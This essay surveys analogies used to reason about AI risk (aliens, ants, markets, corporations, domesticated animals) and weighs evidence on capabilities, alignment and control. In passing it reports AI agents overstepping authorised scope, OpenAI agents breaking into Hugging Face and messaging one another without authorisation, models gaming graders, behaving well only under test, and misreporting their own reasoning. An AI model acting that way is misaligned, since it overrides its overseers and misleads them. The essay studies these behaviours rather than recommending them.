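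Hinton has a separate argument for the claim that AI might harm us. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that AI systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal someone gives them, and might come to want people out of the way as a step towards it. This is close to Bostrom's point that survival and resources help with most goals, and it would apply even to an AI with ordinary aims. As a remedy, Hinton wants developers to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, which suggests he does not think its psychology has to be foreign to ours.

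### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, imagines a much larger difference in ability. Humans stand for superintelligent AI, and ants stand for us. The ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by humans aligned in different ways. He assumes that each kind of alignment works technically, then asks whether the ants should be satisfied with it.

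| What the humans do | Similar idea for AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Perform tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges | Training on immediate tasks | A disease kills colonies and nobody knows why |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Maximising a reward | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies |
| Study freely, but act for the ants only as before | Imitating demonstrations | They identify a deadly fungus and let it spread |
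| Only give the ants information | An AI that only answers questions | The ants can't understand infectious disease |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants recognise | Limiting an AI to actions people understand | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
| Do anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | Protecting a few sacred values | They fill the galaxy to guard ants who never leave Earth |
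| Do what the ants would want if they understood more | Inferring people's preferences from behaviour | A divided council sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

The anteater farm resembles familiar warnings about badly chosen goals, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips. But people can foresee that problem once someone points it out, whereas the ants couldn't have foreseen an anteater farm or understood one afterwards.

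There may be no fact for the council to find about what ants would want from space travel, since an ant that understood the question would hardly be an ant any more. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own idea of what's good for them.

Conitzer finds none of the seven kinds of alignment completely satisfactory. He thinks the methods engineers can already test are relatively unlikely to work well for an AI as far above us as we are above ants. But they could still be valuable for less extreme systems, including some that might kill everyone, and he suspects that many researchers have those systems in mind. He thinks developers of a true superintelligence would have to face some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are moral facts that an AI could discover for itself.

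The memoirs are less bleak if we separate harm from missed opportunities. In four of the seven, ants die of a disease that humans didn't cause but could have done more to stop. Only the anteater farmers leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. Someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe might therefore settle for an AI that only answers questions, if companies could resist giving it more to do. Conitzer accepts that some of these outcomes may be good enough, but wants people to admit what they would be giving up.

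The comparison also assumes a very wide gap. No ant will ever learn what a fungus is, but four grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples alone. We might be more like Nagel's nine-year-olds, who could follow much of what an adult told them. Conitzer thinks nobody can be confident that we can understand everything important, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. That's fair, though they have learned to use it very well anyway.

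### Longer tasks and less familiar situations

Steering should become more urgent as AI approaches general intelligence, the ability to match people across most intellectual work. One reason is that more capable systems do longer jobs with less supervision, so they encounter more situations unlike those in their training. The comparisons with aliens and ants don't explain why the urgency should increase.

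METR measures the length of these jobs with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and estimates how long a task takes those people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

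Longer jobs give a small flaw more chances to matter. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously overstepping its instructions at each decision, and the decisions are independent. It would overstep in about 1% of jobs with ten decisions and about 63% of jobs with a thousand.

Developers haven't solved this problem in their newest models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That doesn't prove that more capable models have a stronger tendency to overstep, because a weaker model might have the same tendency but stop or fail before it did anything that people noticed.

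### Abilities that are harder to measure

Developers also need to know what a system can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. METR could give only a minimum estimate for Mythos Preview because its tasks were too short to reliably measure anything above 16 hours. More broadly, Pachocki says current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. As AI surpasses people in more respects, he finds it increasingly difficult to say exactly how capable it is.

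METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do less well when a task requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

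Time horizons can mislead even on shorter tasks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fall in the easy stretch, so the early rise was less impressive than it looks, but the later ones are harder to dismiss.

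Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messy. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's measure would suggest, and that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability rose far more slowly than those forecasts predicted.

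This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. It's less reassuring about safety, because some dangerous tasks have a clear measure of success. An agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether it has succeeded, so it could be very good at hacking even if it judges research ideas poorly.

### AI that helps to build AI

A flaw in one model also matters more if that model helps to make the next. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models made these ratings. A company can hand over a lot of work without getting much faster, and Anthropic hadn't yet found a sustained doubling of its pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls that the company estimated a speed-up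 of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its estimate on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Its estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier ones partly because it included models Anthropic hadn't released.

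METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic without AI's help would have been moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster.

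People still direct the work. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and Fortune (2026) reported something similar about OpenAI in September. More than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems largely take over the work of building better ones, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but wasn't confident. The models' failure to design a useful test suggests one possible obstacle, since AI can't take over research if it can't tell which questions are worth asking.

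That obstacle could make steering harder. Alignment researchers need good tests, and the models did badly at designing them. If AI speeds up work where success is easy to check and leaves the rest to people, the abilities of new models could grow faster than anyone's means of testing them.

### Whether oversight is keeping up

Developers are also losing some of their ability to monitor AI by reading its chain of thought, and outside oversight is even weaker. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton, signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures. In Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton compares regulation to a steering wheel and says AI companies want to develop a very fast car without one.

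Some of the evidence is encouraging. Pachocki calls Astra "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, and it's also more capable, so alignment and ability can improve together. But a better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half. OpenAI also shelved Astra's successor, which shows that one improvement doesn't guarantee the next.

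Others would question whether urgency should depend on general intelligence. Pachocki himself says AI doesn't need to match every human ability to be very dangerous, only to surpass enough of them. Conitzer describes a system that kills everyone with a rapidly deployed organism even though it understands much of the world less well than we do. People who regard AI as a normal technology also tend to doubt there is a sudden threshold. On this view, developers should care about steering at every level of ability, including that of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice today.

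This seems right about the threshold, since a company that waits for general intelligence before taking alignment seriously could easily wait too long, especially if nobody agrees on when it has arrived. But steering can still gradually become more urgent as mistakes do more harm and people have less time to correct them.

### When general intelligence might arrive

Russell's aliens helpfully announce when they're coming. Forecasts about AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

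| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, in 2019 | Superintelligent AI | About 80 years |
| Hinton | Superintelligent AI | 5–20 years |
| Experts, in spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Christiano, in November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |

Russell's own forecast for superintelligence was longer than the 30–50 years his aliens would take to arrive. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, he calls his forecast more conservative than a typical AI researcher's, and warns that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if only one breakthrough remained. He wanted people to start preparing even though he expected them to have plenty of time.

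The expert median comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey in April and May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra. The experts gave a median 80% chance that such AI would exist by 2100, and the 2050 figure applies only if it does. Combining the two medians gives a rough chance of 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), so the typical expert wasn't saying it would probably arrive by then. The definition is also demanding, because an AI could transform programming and hacking long before it outperformed nearly every lawyer, teacher and architect.

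Christiano is warning about a different situation, in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth instead of people (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*, 2026). He told an audience in Toronto that the chance of this would be something like a coin toss if laboratories built AI as fast as they could and nobody intervened. In September, he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. The Toronto estimate depends on those conditions, so we can't tell from the two figures how much he has changed his mind.

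Such estimates can lose their conditions as people repeat them. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months". Hinton, who was about to brief European Union leaders, summed up the lectures with "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". A post in the same article then describes 18 months as a timeline for AI outsmarting humanity. Picturing AI as an approaching fleet makes it easier to mistake a risk estimate for an arrival date.

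Hinton admits that he has little basis for his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He has called it a gut feeling, and told Keen On it means that nobody has a clue. Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the estimate was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That's a good reason to act on a 10% risk, but it doesn't address Huang's doubt that the risk is anywhere near 10%.

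### Aliens arrive finished

The comparison fails most clearly because people build AI themselves. They build it one version after another, and can test each version, change it or decide not to release it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra. Russell's aliens arrive with their abilities and aims already settled, so people can only prepare for them.

Hinton's other comparisons allow for this. In a 2025 interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he likens today's AI to a cute tiger cub, which grows up in its owner's house. Awesome Capital (2025) quotes him explaining that he puts the risk no higher than 10% to 20% because "we're still making them and we're pretty ingenious". He thinks people could deliberately give AI good values, as nobody did for humans, but that competition between companies is determining those values instead.

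Anthropic is an example of that pressure. Its chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, but METR found that the company was still improving its models at about twice its earlier pace in October, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. In Russell's story, humanity and the aliens are separate, but in the real case some of the people who should be responding to the warning are building the AI. Time points out that Russell himself spent the first half of his career speeding up AI's arrival.

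A model withheld from customers can still have an effect. Companies use unreleased models in their own research, where they can help build the next version. Testing a model just before public release could therefore be too late for some of the most important risks.

Building AI in versions helps only if people have time to learn from each one. Suppose that developers need 12 weeks to test a model and fix what they find, and that a jump in ability large enough to require new tests comes every 24 weeks. They have 12 weeks to spare. If progress doubles in speed, they have none. At three times the speed, the top of METR's range, the next jump comes four weeks before they finish. They would also have to find the faults in time, which is harder if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

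Developers could shorten the testing, perhaps with AI's help, or slow the jumps down. In the example, returning to the earlier pace would give the testers back their 12 spare weeks. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have a shared set of safety standards.

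## Markets, bureaucracies and animals as unfamiliar agents

Russell's aliens are frightening because they are powerful and nobody knows what they will do. But people already live with powerful things that don't think as humans do. A rise in interest rates can make a family lose its house even though nobody meant them harm, and pleading won't lower the rate. Some social scientists consider markets and bureaucracies better comparisons for AI than aliens, partly because people have had a long time to learn how to restrain them.

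In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi respond to the cartoon of a language model as a masked monster. They accept that the model is a monster but say it looks familiar. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post about the essay, Shalizi explains that a model simplifies the chaos of what people have written online, much as a market or a state simplifies a society. He considers models recent and "still-minor" members of a family that also includes corporations. The older members "actually run on human beings", so a bureaucracy stops if its clerks stay at home, while a language model keeps running.

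### What a price leaves out

When frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises, and a café owner in Leeds buys less coffee even if she has never heard of the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price condenses a lot of information into a number people can act on. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that language models do something similar with text. On their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants.

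Condensing information always loses some of it. The price of coffee doesn't reflect how much carbon its producers released unless a government taxes carbon. A language model tends to be most accurate about situations that are common in its training text and least accurate about rare or new ones.

People also learn to exploit whatever the summary leaves out. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Traders there sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grain needs a score of 80 to count as first grade. The owner of a grain elevator buys one bushel that scores 90 and, for less money, another that scores 70, then mixes them and sells both as first grade. The farmers knew something was wrong but had trouble explaining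 what, because the grading looked like a technical matter.

An AI agent that satisfies its grader without doing its task exploits the same kind of gap. Bureaucracies have long had this problem. In Maoist China, provincial statistics overstated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. So if AI is like these older systems, that's no reason to expect it to be harmless.

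### Rules instead of values

Farrell and Shalizi wrote the 2025 *Science* article with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. Its main claim is that large models aren't intelligent agents. People perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals, while a model reorganises what people have already written. The four argue that we take chatbots for agents because we like to pass on information through characters, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

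Some researchers consider AI models a "cultural technology", like writing or print. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, and he sees language models more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds.

If that's right, there's no mind to align, and people should respond to AI as they did to earlier technologies, by building institutions to manage its effects. Print led to editors, peer review and libel laws. Markets led to deposit insurance and financial regulators. These institutions worked unevenly, and people had to fight for them and keep revising them, but they didn't depend on the technology having good values. Farrell and colleagues also suggest building groups of different models that debate one another, so that no single summary of human culture dominates.

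In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi explain why they wouldn't hand the work of institutions to a well-aligned AI. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration, an American agency, had to help unemployed people immediately and stimulate the economy. Spending more on one aim could mean doing less for the other, and there was no formula for weighing them against each other. Officials settled such questions by arguing, compromising and adjusting to what other officials did. A language model would readily propose a balance, but there is no agreed way to measure whether it chose well.

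Farrell and Shalizi also cite research comparing human clerks with algorithms that make similar decisions. A good clerk who meets a case the rules weren't written for uses it to understand the policy better, whereas an algorithm applies the boundaries it learned in training, perhaps with too much confidence. This is close to Pachocki's worry about generalisation, though Farrell and Shalizi reach it without assuming that the system has any values.

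### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They don't think keeping control requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Researchers may invent a better method in a year, but companies then have to build products with it, and organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work. A model that reads scans well, for instance, doesn't help patients until a hospital has decided who checks its readings and who answers for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people will spend more and more of their working lives supervising AI.

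In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objects to calling AI "normal" because something on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal. Narayanan agrees that AI will be transformative but thinks its slow spread leaves people a lot of say in how it changes things.

In 2025 they mainly advised governments to build resilience, so that society could absorb failures and recover from them. They warned that extreme measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. This argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes, as a review on the legal site Jotwell points out.

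Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, thinks comparisons with the printing press or the Industrial Revolution give people a false sense of security. She says in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that AI differs in its speed, scale and persistence. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show the essay is wrong. A stronger objection is that adoption can be slow everywhere while a few systems are already hard to control. The Hugging Face attack began in a company's own tests, so it didn't depend on customers adopting anything.

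### When the library starts to act

The attack is hard to reconcile with the view of AI as a library or a market. A library catalogue contains a great deal of human knowledge, but it doesn't look for ways around obstacles.

| | Library catalogue | Price system | Corporation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condenses human knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works towards a target | No | No | Yes | Yes |
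| Tries another route when something blocks it | No | Only as buyers and sellers do | Through its staff | Yes |
| Can act for hours without people | No | No | Rarely | Yes |

A price system adjusts to obstacles. If a canal closes, prices change and goods travel by another route. But the market as a whole isn't trying to deliver anything, and a merchant has to decide that each diversion is worth the money. An AI agent, by contrast, can receive a target and spend a day choosing its own steps toward it.

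Farrell and Shalizi wrote in May 2026 that existing AI, like the older social technologies, has nothing that could reasonably count as intentions. They noted that a language model isn't an optimiser, even though an optimiser adjusts its weights during training. They also cited evidence that models become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. If so, an agent might get confused before finishing a long, harmful plan. Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were organised enough to break into another company, so confusion isn't a dependable safeguard.

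Farrell and Shalizi gave a fuller answer in October, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They acknowledge that agents have solved major mathematical problems and hacked into other people's websites, and that this has unsettled those who dismissed AI as a parrot. They compare AI to the Homeric epics instead. In the 1930s, the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics for hours. The singers put each performance together from stock characters, phrases and situations rather than memorising thousands of lines, so it came out differently every time.

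Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, describes a language model as an epic that also contains practical knowledge such as mathematics and computer code. In his account, an agent generates a story about what someone in its position would do next, and then does it. He still denies that this is an individual intelligence in the making, but says AI could become a "self mobilizing myth".

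This explains how an agent could act out ambition or loyalty without having either, and it fits well with the idea that language models write characters. It explains less about why the agents kept trying. Singers presumably drop a scene that bores the audience, but developers reward an agent thousands of times for reaching a result, which can make it persistent in a way that stories alone would not. The reply also gives up much of the practical advantage of calling AI a technology, because Hugging Face needed protection from the agents whether they had minds or were acting out a story.

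Another incident in 2026 does fit the older argument. According to Rosen, the United States nearly had a military confrontation with China over a ship that supposedly carried nuclear material. American forces were ready to board it when they realised that AI had invented the intelligence behind the report. If her account is accurate, the danger came from an institution relying on a bad summary, not from an AI pursuing its own goal, and a person who checked the sources would have helped more than better values in the model.

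### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the year's incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026. They distinguish alignment, which changes the AI system itself, from control, which puts safeguards around it. They think OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack with known control methods, and that companies would now do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment.

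This kind of control doesn't depend on how an AI thinks. A locked door works equally well against an alien, a dishonest employee or a faulty machine, as long as none of them can open it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem. They want research into better methods, tools that make existing methods easier to use, and standards for company organisation so that staff use these methods. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

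They list several mistakes in their original 2025 essay. They paid too little attention to accidents that happen during development and testing rather than in widespread use. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining poor in others. These corrections are substantial because the essay relied on people and organisations to keep AI under control.

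But they think the incidents support their view that danger will appear gradually. The agents misbehaved in public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted strongly. This is encouraging, but any agent that hid its traces well would be missing from the list of incidents, so the known cases would look clumsy even if others weren't.

### Corporations

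A corporation is more like an AI agent than a market is, because it pursues goals and changes its plans when they fail. It can also pursue a goal that none of its members holds. Imagine a food company where everyone would like children to eat less sugar. The marketing manager has a sales target, the chemist has instructions to improve the taste, and the directors answer to pension funds that want a return. The company keeps selling more sugar to children, and replacing the manager wouldn't change this if her successor had the same target.

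Groups of AI agents might also produce results of this kind, and developers who tested one agent at a time could miss them. This is also a difficulty for the proposal to have models debate each other, since OpenAI's agents spread information and encouragement when they could have checked one another. But Farrell and colleagues had in mind models with different perspectives, not hundreds of agents from one developer.

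The law treats a corporation as a legal person, so people can sue it. Auditors read its accounts, regulators inspect its factories, and courts can break it up. These methods of control often fail, but they don't require anyone to understand what, if anything, the corporation is thinking.

A corporation is easier to control because it consists of people. An accountant can refuse to sign, an engineer can call a journalist, and fear of prison may make a director behave better. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote that executives will be able to say "jump" and have millions of agents ask "how high?". They reply that a gap between an order and its execution is sometimes useful, because junior staff know things that their superiors don't. The gap can also protect the public. A company whose agents did exactly what it told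 them would have goal-aligned AI, but it would lose the employees who now refuse.

An AI agent owns nothing a court could take, so liability has to fall on the company behind it. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident, and a safeguard would remove that risk.

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm to everyone | Most the company can expect to lose | Most it would pay for the safeguard |
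|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

Liability gives the company the right incentive to prevent the smaller accident. The safeguard against the larger one is worth $100 billion to the world, but the company would refuse to pay even $1 billion for it, because it can't lose more than it owns. Insurance requirements would help somewhat, but governments would have to require the safeguard in advance for disasters on that scale. Liability therefore works better against break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than against the catastrophes that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

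### Breeding, training and fences

People also have thousands of years of experience steering animals, whose minds are unlike their own. A shepherd can't know what it's like to be his dog, but he can breed from the dogs that herd well, train them with rewards and shut them in at night. In AI safety terms, breeding and training are alignment, and shutting the dogs in is control.

A trained guide dog will refuse an order to cross a road if a car is coming, and Pachocki would want something similar from a value-aligned AI. The dog does this without a theory of human values, so reliable good behaviour doesn't always need a humanlike mind. But dogs aren't very alien. They are social mammals that get frightened and attached much as we do, and their ancestors lived alongside people for a very long time. Training a less humanlike animal, such as an octopus, to do the same job would be a better test.

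The computer scientist Joshua Joseph uses domestication to teach people about AI agents that nobody controls. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he predicts that agents will multiply and that some will have no owner who can control or answer for them. He also sees two limits to the comparison. We may not want to extend our moral feelings about animals to AI, and people usually picture a dangerous animal making one violent attack, whereas a swarm of agents might do harm gradually, with no single agent posing much risk.

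### Levin on goals nobody put there

In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, the biologist Michael Levin argues that even simple systems can have goals and abilities that their makers didn't design. His laboratory grows small moving bodies called Anthrobots from human cells. He is heartened that the first major new ability they showed was healing, but warns that other surprises may be less pleasant.

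One experiment he cites, which he ran with Zhang and Goldstein, used sorting programs instead of living cells. In an ordinary sorting program, a central procedure rearranges a list of numbers. The researchers instead had each number follow a rule of its own, such as swapping places with the number on its left if that one was larger. They made some of the numbers unable to move, like damaged cells in a body. The lists could still sort themselves fairly well, and sometimes became less orderly for a while before getting past an obstacle. When the researchers mixed numbers that followed different rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster during the sorting, although the code contained no instruction to cluster.

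Levin takes such results as a sign that we let minds into the physical world more than we make them, a view he admits is highly controversial. The experiment doesn't require that view. The gathering follows from the rules just as the sorting does, and may be a side effect of how the different rules move numbers. A behaviour that nobody foresaw didn't necessarily come from anywhere else. OpenAI's agents weren't told to conspire either, but the company thinks their unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents worked together.

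Levin's advice about where to look for an AI's mind is easier to accept. He thinks a chatbot's words may tell us nothing about whatever mind the system has, just as one half of a human brain can't speak for itself. He would rather study behavior that nobody rewarded or programmed, and he hopes that learning to communicate with unusual biological minds will prepare us for stranger ones. Claude's false account of how it did a sum supports a weaker version of his claim about words. But the concepts Claude can put into words also affect how it behaves.

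Levin also compares AI to children. Parents have to decide how far to impose their own standards and how far to let a child's tendencies develop, and the parents change in the process. He doubts that anyone can align AI to "human values" while societies disagree about matters as basic as free thought. That's a fair objection to aligning AI to a complete set of values, but people who disagree about free thought can still agree that an AI shouldn't break into a hospital's computers.

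### What animals can't do

Developers publish a good deal about how they test AI, and later models may learn from this in pre-training, whereas a dog can't read its trainer's book. A model that recognises a test can behave well for as long as the test lasts. A dog may also behave well only when its owner is watching, but usually because it has learned who gives out treats.

Language makes AI easier to steer in other ways. An owner can spend weeks teaching a dog to stay out of the kitchen, but a sentence is enough to tell an AI agent which files to leave alone. People can also ask it what it plans to do. But language also lets it invent an excuse, persuade someone to lift a restriction or, as at Hugging Face, recruit other agents.

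Animals are also a poor guide to dealing with agents smarter than we are. An elephant is much stronger than its handler but can't outplan him, and breeders can stop breeding from animals that turn out badly. Breeders have never domesticated anything that understood breeding better than they did, so their record is limited evidence about superintelligent AI.

Stopping a dangerous animal is relatively easy because it is in one place. Joseph says that to shut off a rogue AI, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it was running on and whoever was responsible for that hardware, and then have a way to force a shutdown. The AI might be spread over many computers, or running in a foreign data centre where the American authorities couldn't enforce an order.

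## The dispute over arguing from analogies, and what metaphors do to listeners

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) argues that people present analogies as explanations but use them as arguments. Someone who wants strict controls on AI can compare it to an alien or a tiger cub, and someone who doesn't can compare it to a library or a guide dog. Barnett thinks people should rely on such comparisons much less because they can pick whichever one suits their position.

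Barnett lists ten examples of analogies for AI. Stuart Russell said that building superintelligent AI was "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Others compared AI to an engineered virus, a spirit that programmers summon, or an octopus that doesn't exist yet. Barnett accepts analogies like these can help explain an idea. But he thinks listeners also come away with a detailed picture of how AI will behave, as if someone had given them a credible model, when nobody has. This can happen even if the speaker never meant the comparison as a model.

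### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett's main example comes from an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee comparison shows a carefully raised AI could turn out badly, but says it doesn't show that this is likely. In the same interview, Cotra said Google Maps was a poor comparison because people wrote its behaviour by hand. Barnett wants people to judge the chimpanzee comparison just as strictly.

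Barnett says an analogy can explain a new idea, convey a mental picture, or serve as one case in a class of similar cases. In Barnett's view, only the last use provides much evidence, and only if whoever uses the analogy looks for all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit the argument, to estimate how often something happens.

But people can disagree about which class to use. One commenter replied that golden retrievers were the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 species and people have tried to domesticate 20 of them and succeeded with 14. They have then domesticated 1.4% of all species but 70% of the ones they tried. Barnett would presumably prefer the second figure, since he points out that developers select AIs for good behaviour and hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees.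 That is a good reply, but it depends on how training works and not much on the comparison with animals.

### Barnett's own picture

Barnett also expects AIs to be "born directly into our society" and to fill jobs shaped for humans. He expects them to have learned from our data, share many of our concepts, and befriend hundreds of millions of people. He thinks progress will probably be gradual, and that oversight will increase as AI has larger effects. He says this passage is a deliberately evocative picture, "not an argument," meant to let readers compare his expectations with their own.

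Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on the post, thought the passage was a disguised analogy. It never mentions children, but it describes AIs much as people describe children growing up in a community, which makes the constant presence of AIs sound reassuring. The same facts would have sounded alarming if the passage had begun with incomprehensible minds whose goals nobody could see. Barnett answered that he had clearly labelled the passage as a picture. He had, but by his own account a picture can mislead people whatever the speaker intends, so his could still mislead despite the label.

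David Manheim, another commenter, objects that Barnett calls his picture a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends without giving his reasoning. Manheim considers this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and thinks an explicit analogy at least makes clear what the argument is. He also points out that nobody can directly observe future AI systems.

The two sides may disagree less than their analogies suggest. One defender of the alien comparison said he also accepted nearly all of Barnett's description. He rejected as false only the claim that "our engineering" will directly determine how AIs behave. The Hugging Face attack supports him, because OpenAI chose the rewards and the tests but not the attack. Researchers can investigate how much control developers have over behaviour without deciding whether AI is more like an alien or a child.

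### Trying the replies on one sentence

The replies to Barnett are easier to judge when applied to a single sentence, such as "AI is like an alien species."

Ruthenis defends analogies on the grounds that they make their assumptions explicit. Saying that AI is like an alien mind tells listeners that the speaker is making a comparison, so they can ask where it fails. But it doesn't tell them which features the speaker has in mind. One listener may take it to mean that AI thinks in unfamiliar ways, and another that AI is powerful and hostile. Listeners can't be sure which assumptions the speaker is making unless someone asks.

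Another commenter thought people should judge an analogy by the point it is used to make, and not by how similar the two things are overall. Physicists compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that strings are made of different stuff. Our sentence makes no definite point, so it needs a second half:

- "AI is like an alien species, so don't assume that it will extend a rule as a person would." This is reasonable, because the two share a relevant feature. We have little experience of how either would generalise.
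- "AI is like an alien species, so it will want our planet." This adds a motive that nobody has shown AI to have.

I think this is the best of the replies, but it concedes much of what Barnett wants, because once people have to state the point, they can look for direct evidence about it. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) describes metaphors as useful aids to intuition, but cautions against trusting any claim that AI will certainly cause something because it is "just like" something else.

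A third commenter argued that the alien comparison mainly means "we have no idea what this will do". People can easily imagine friendly, hostile or indifferent aliens, so the comparison shouldn't make them confident of anything. On this view, comparing future AI to today's chatbots is riskier, because people may assume that methods that are safe enough now will stay safe.

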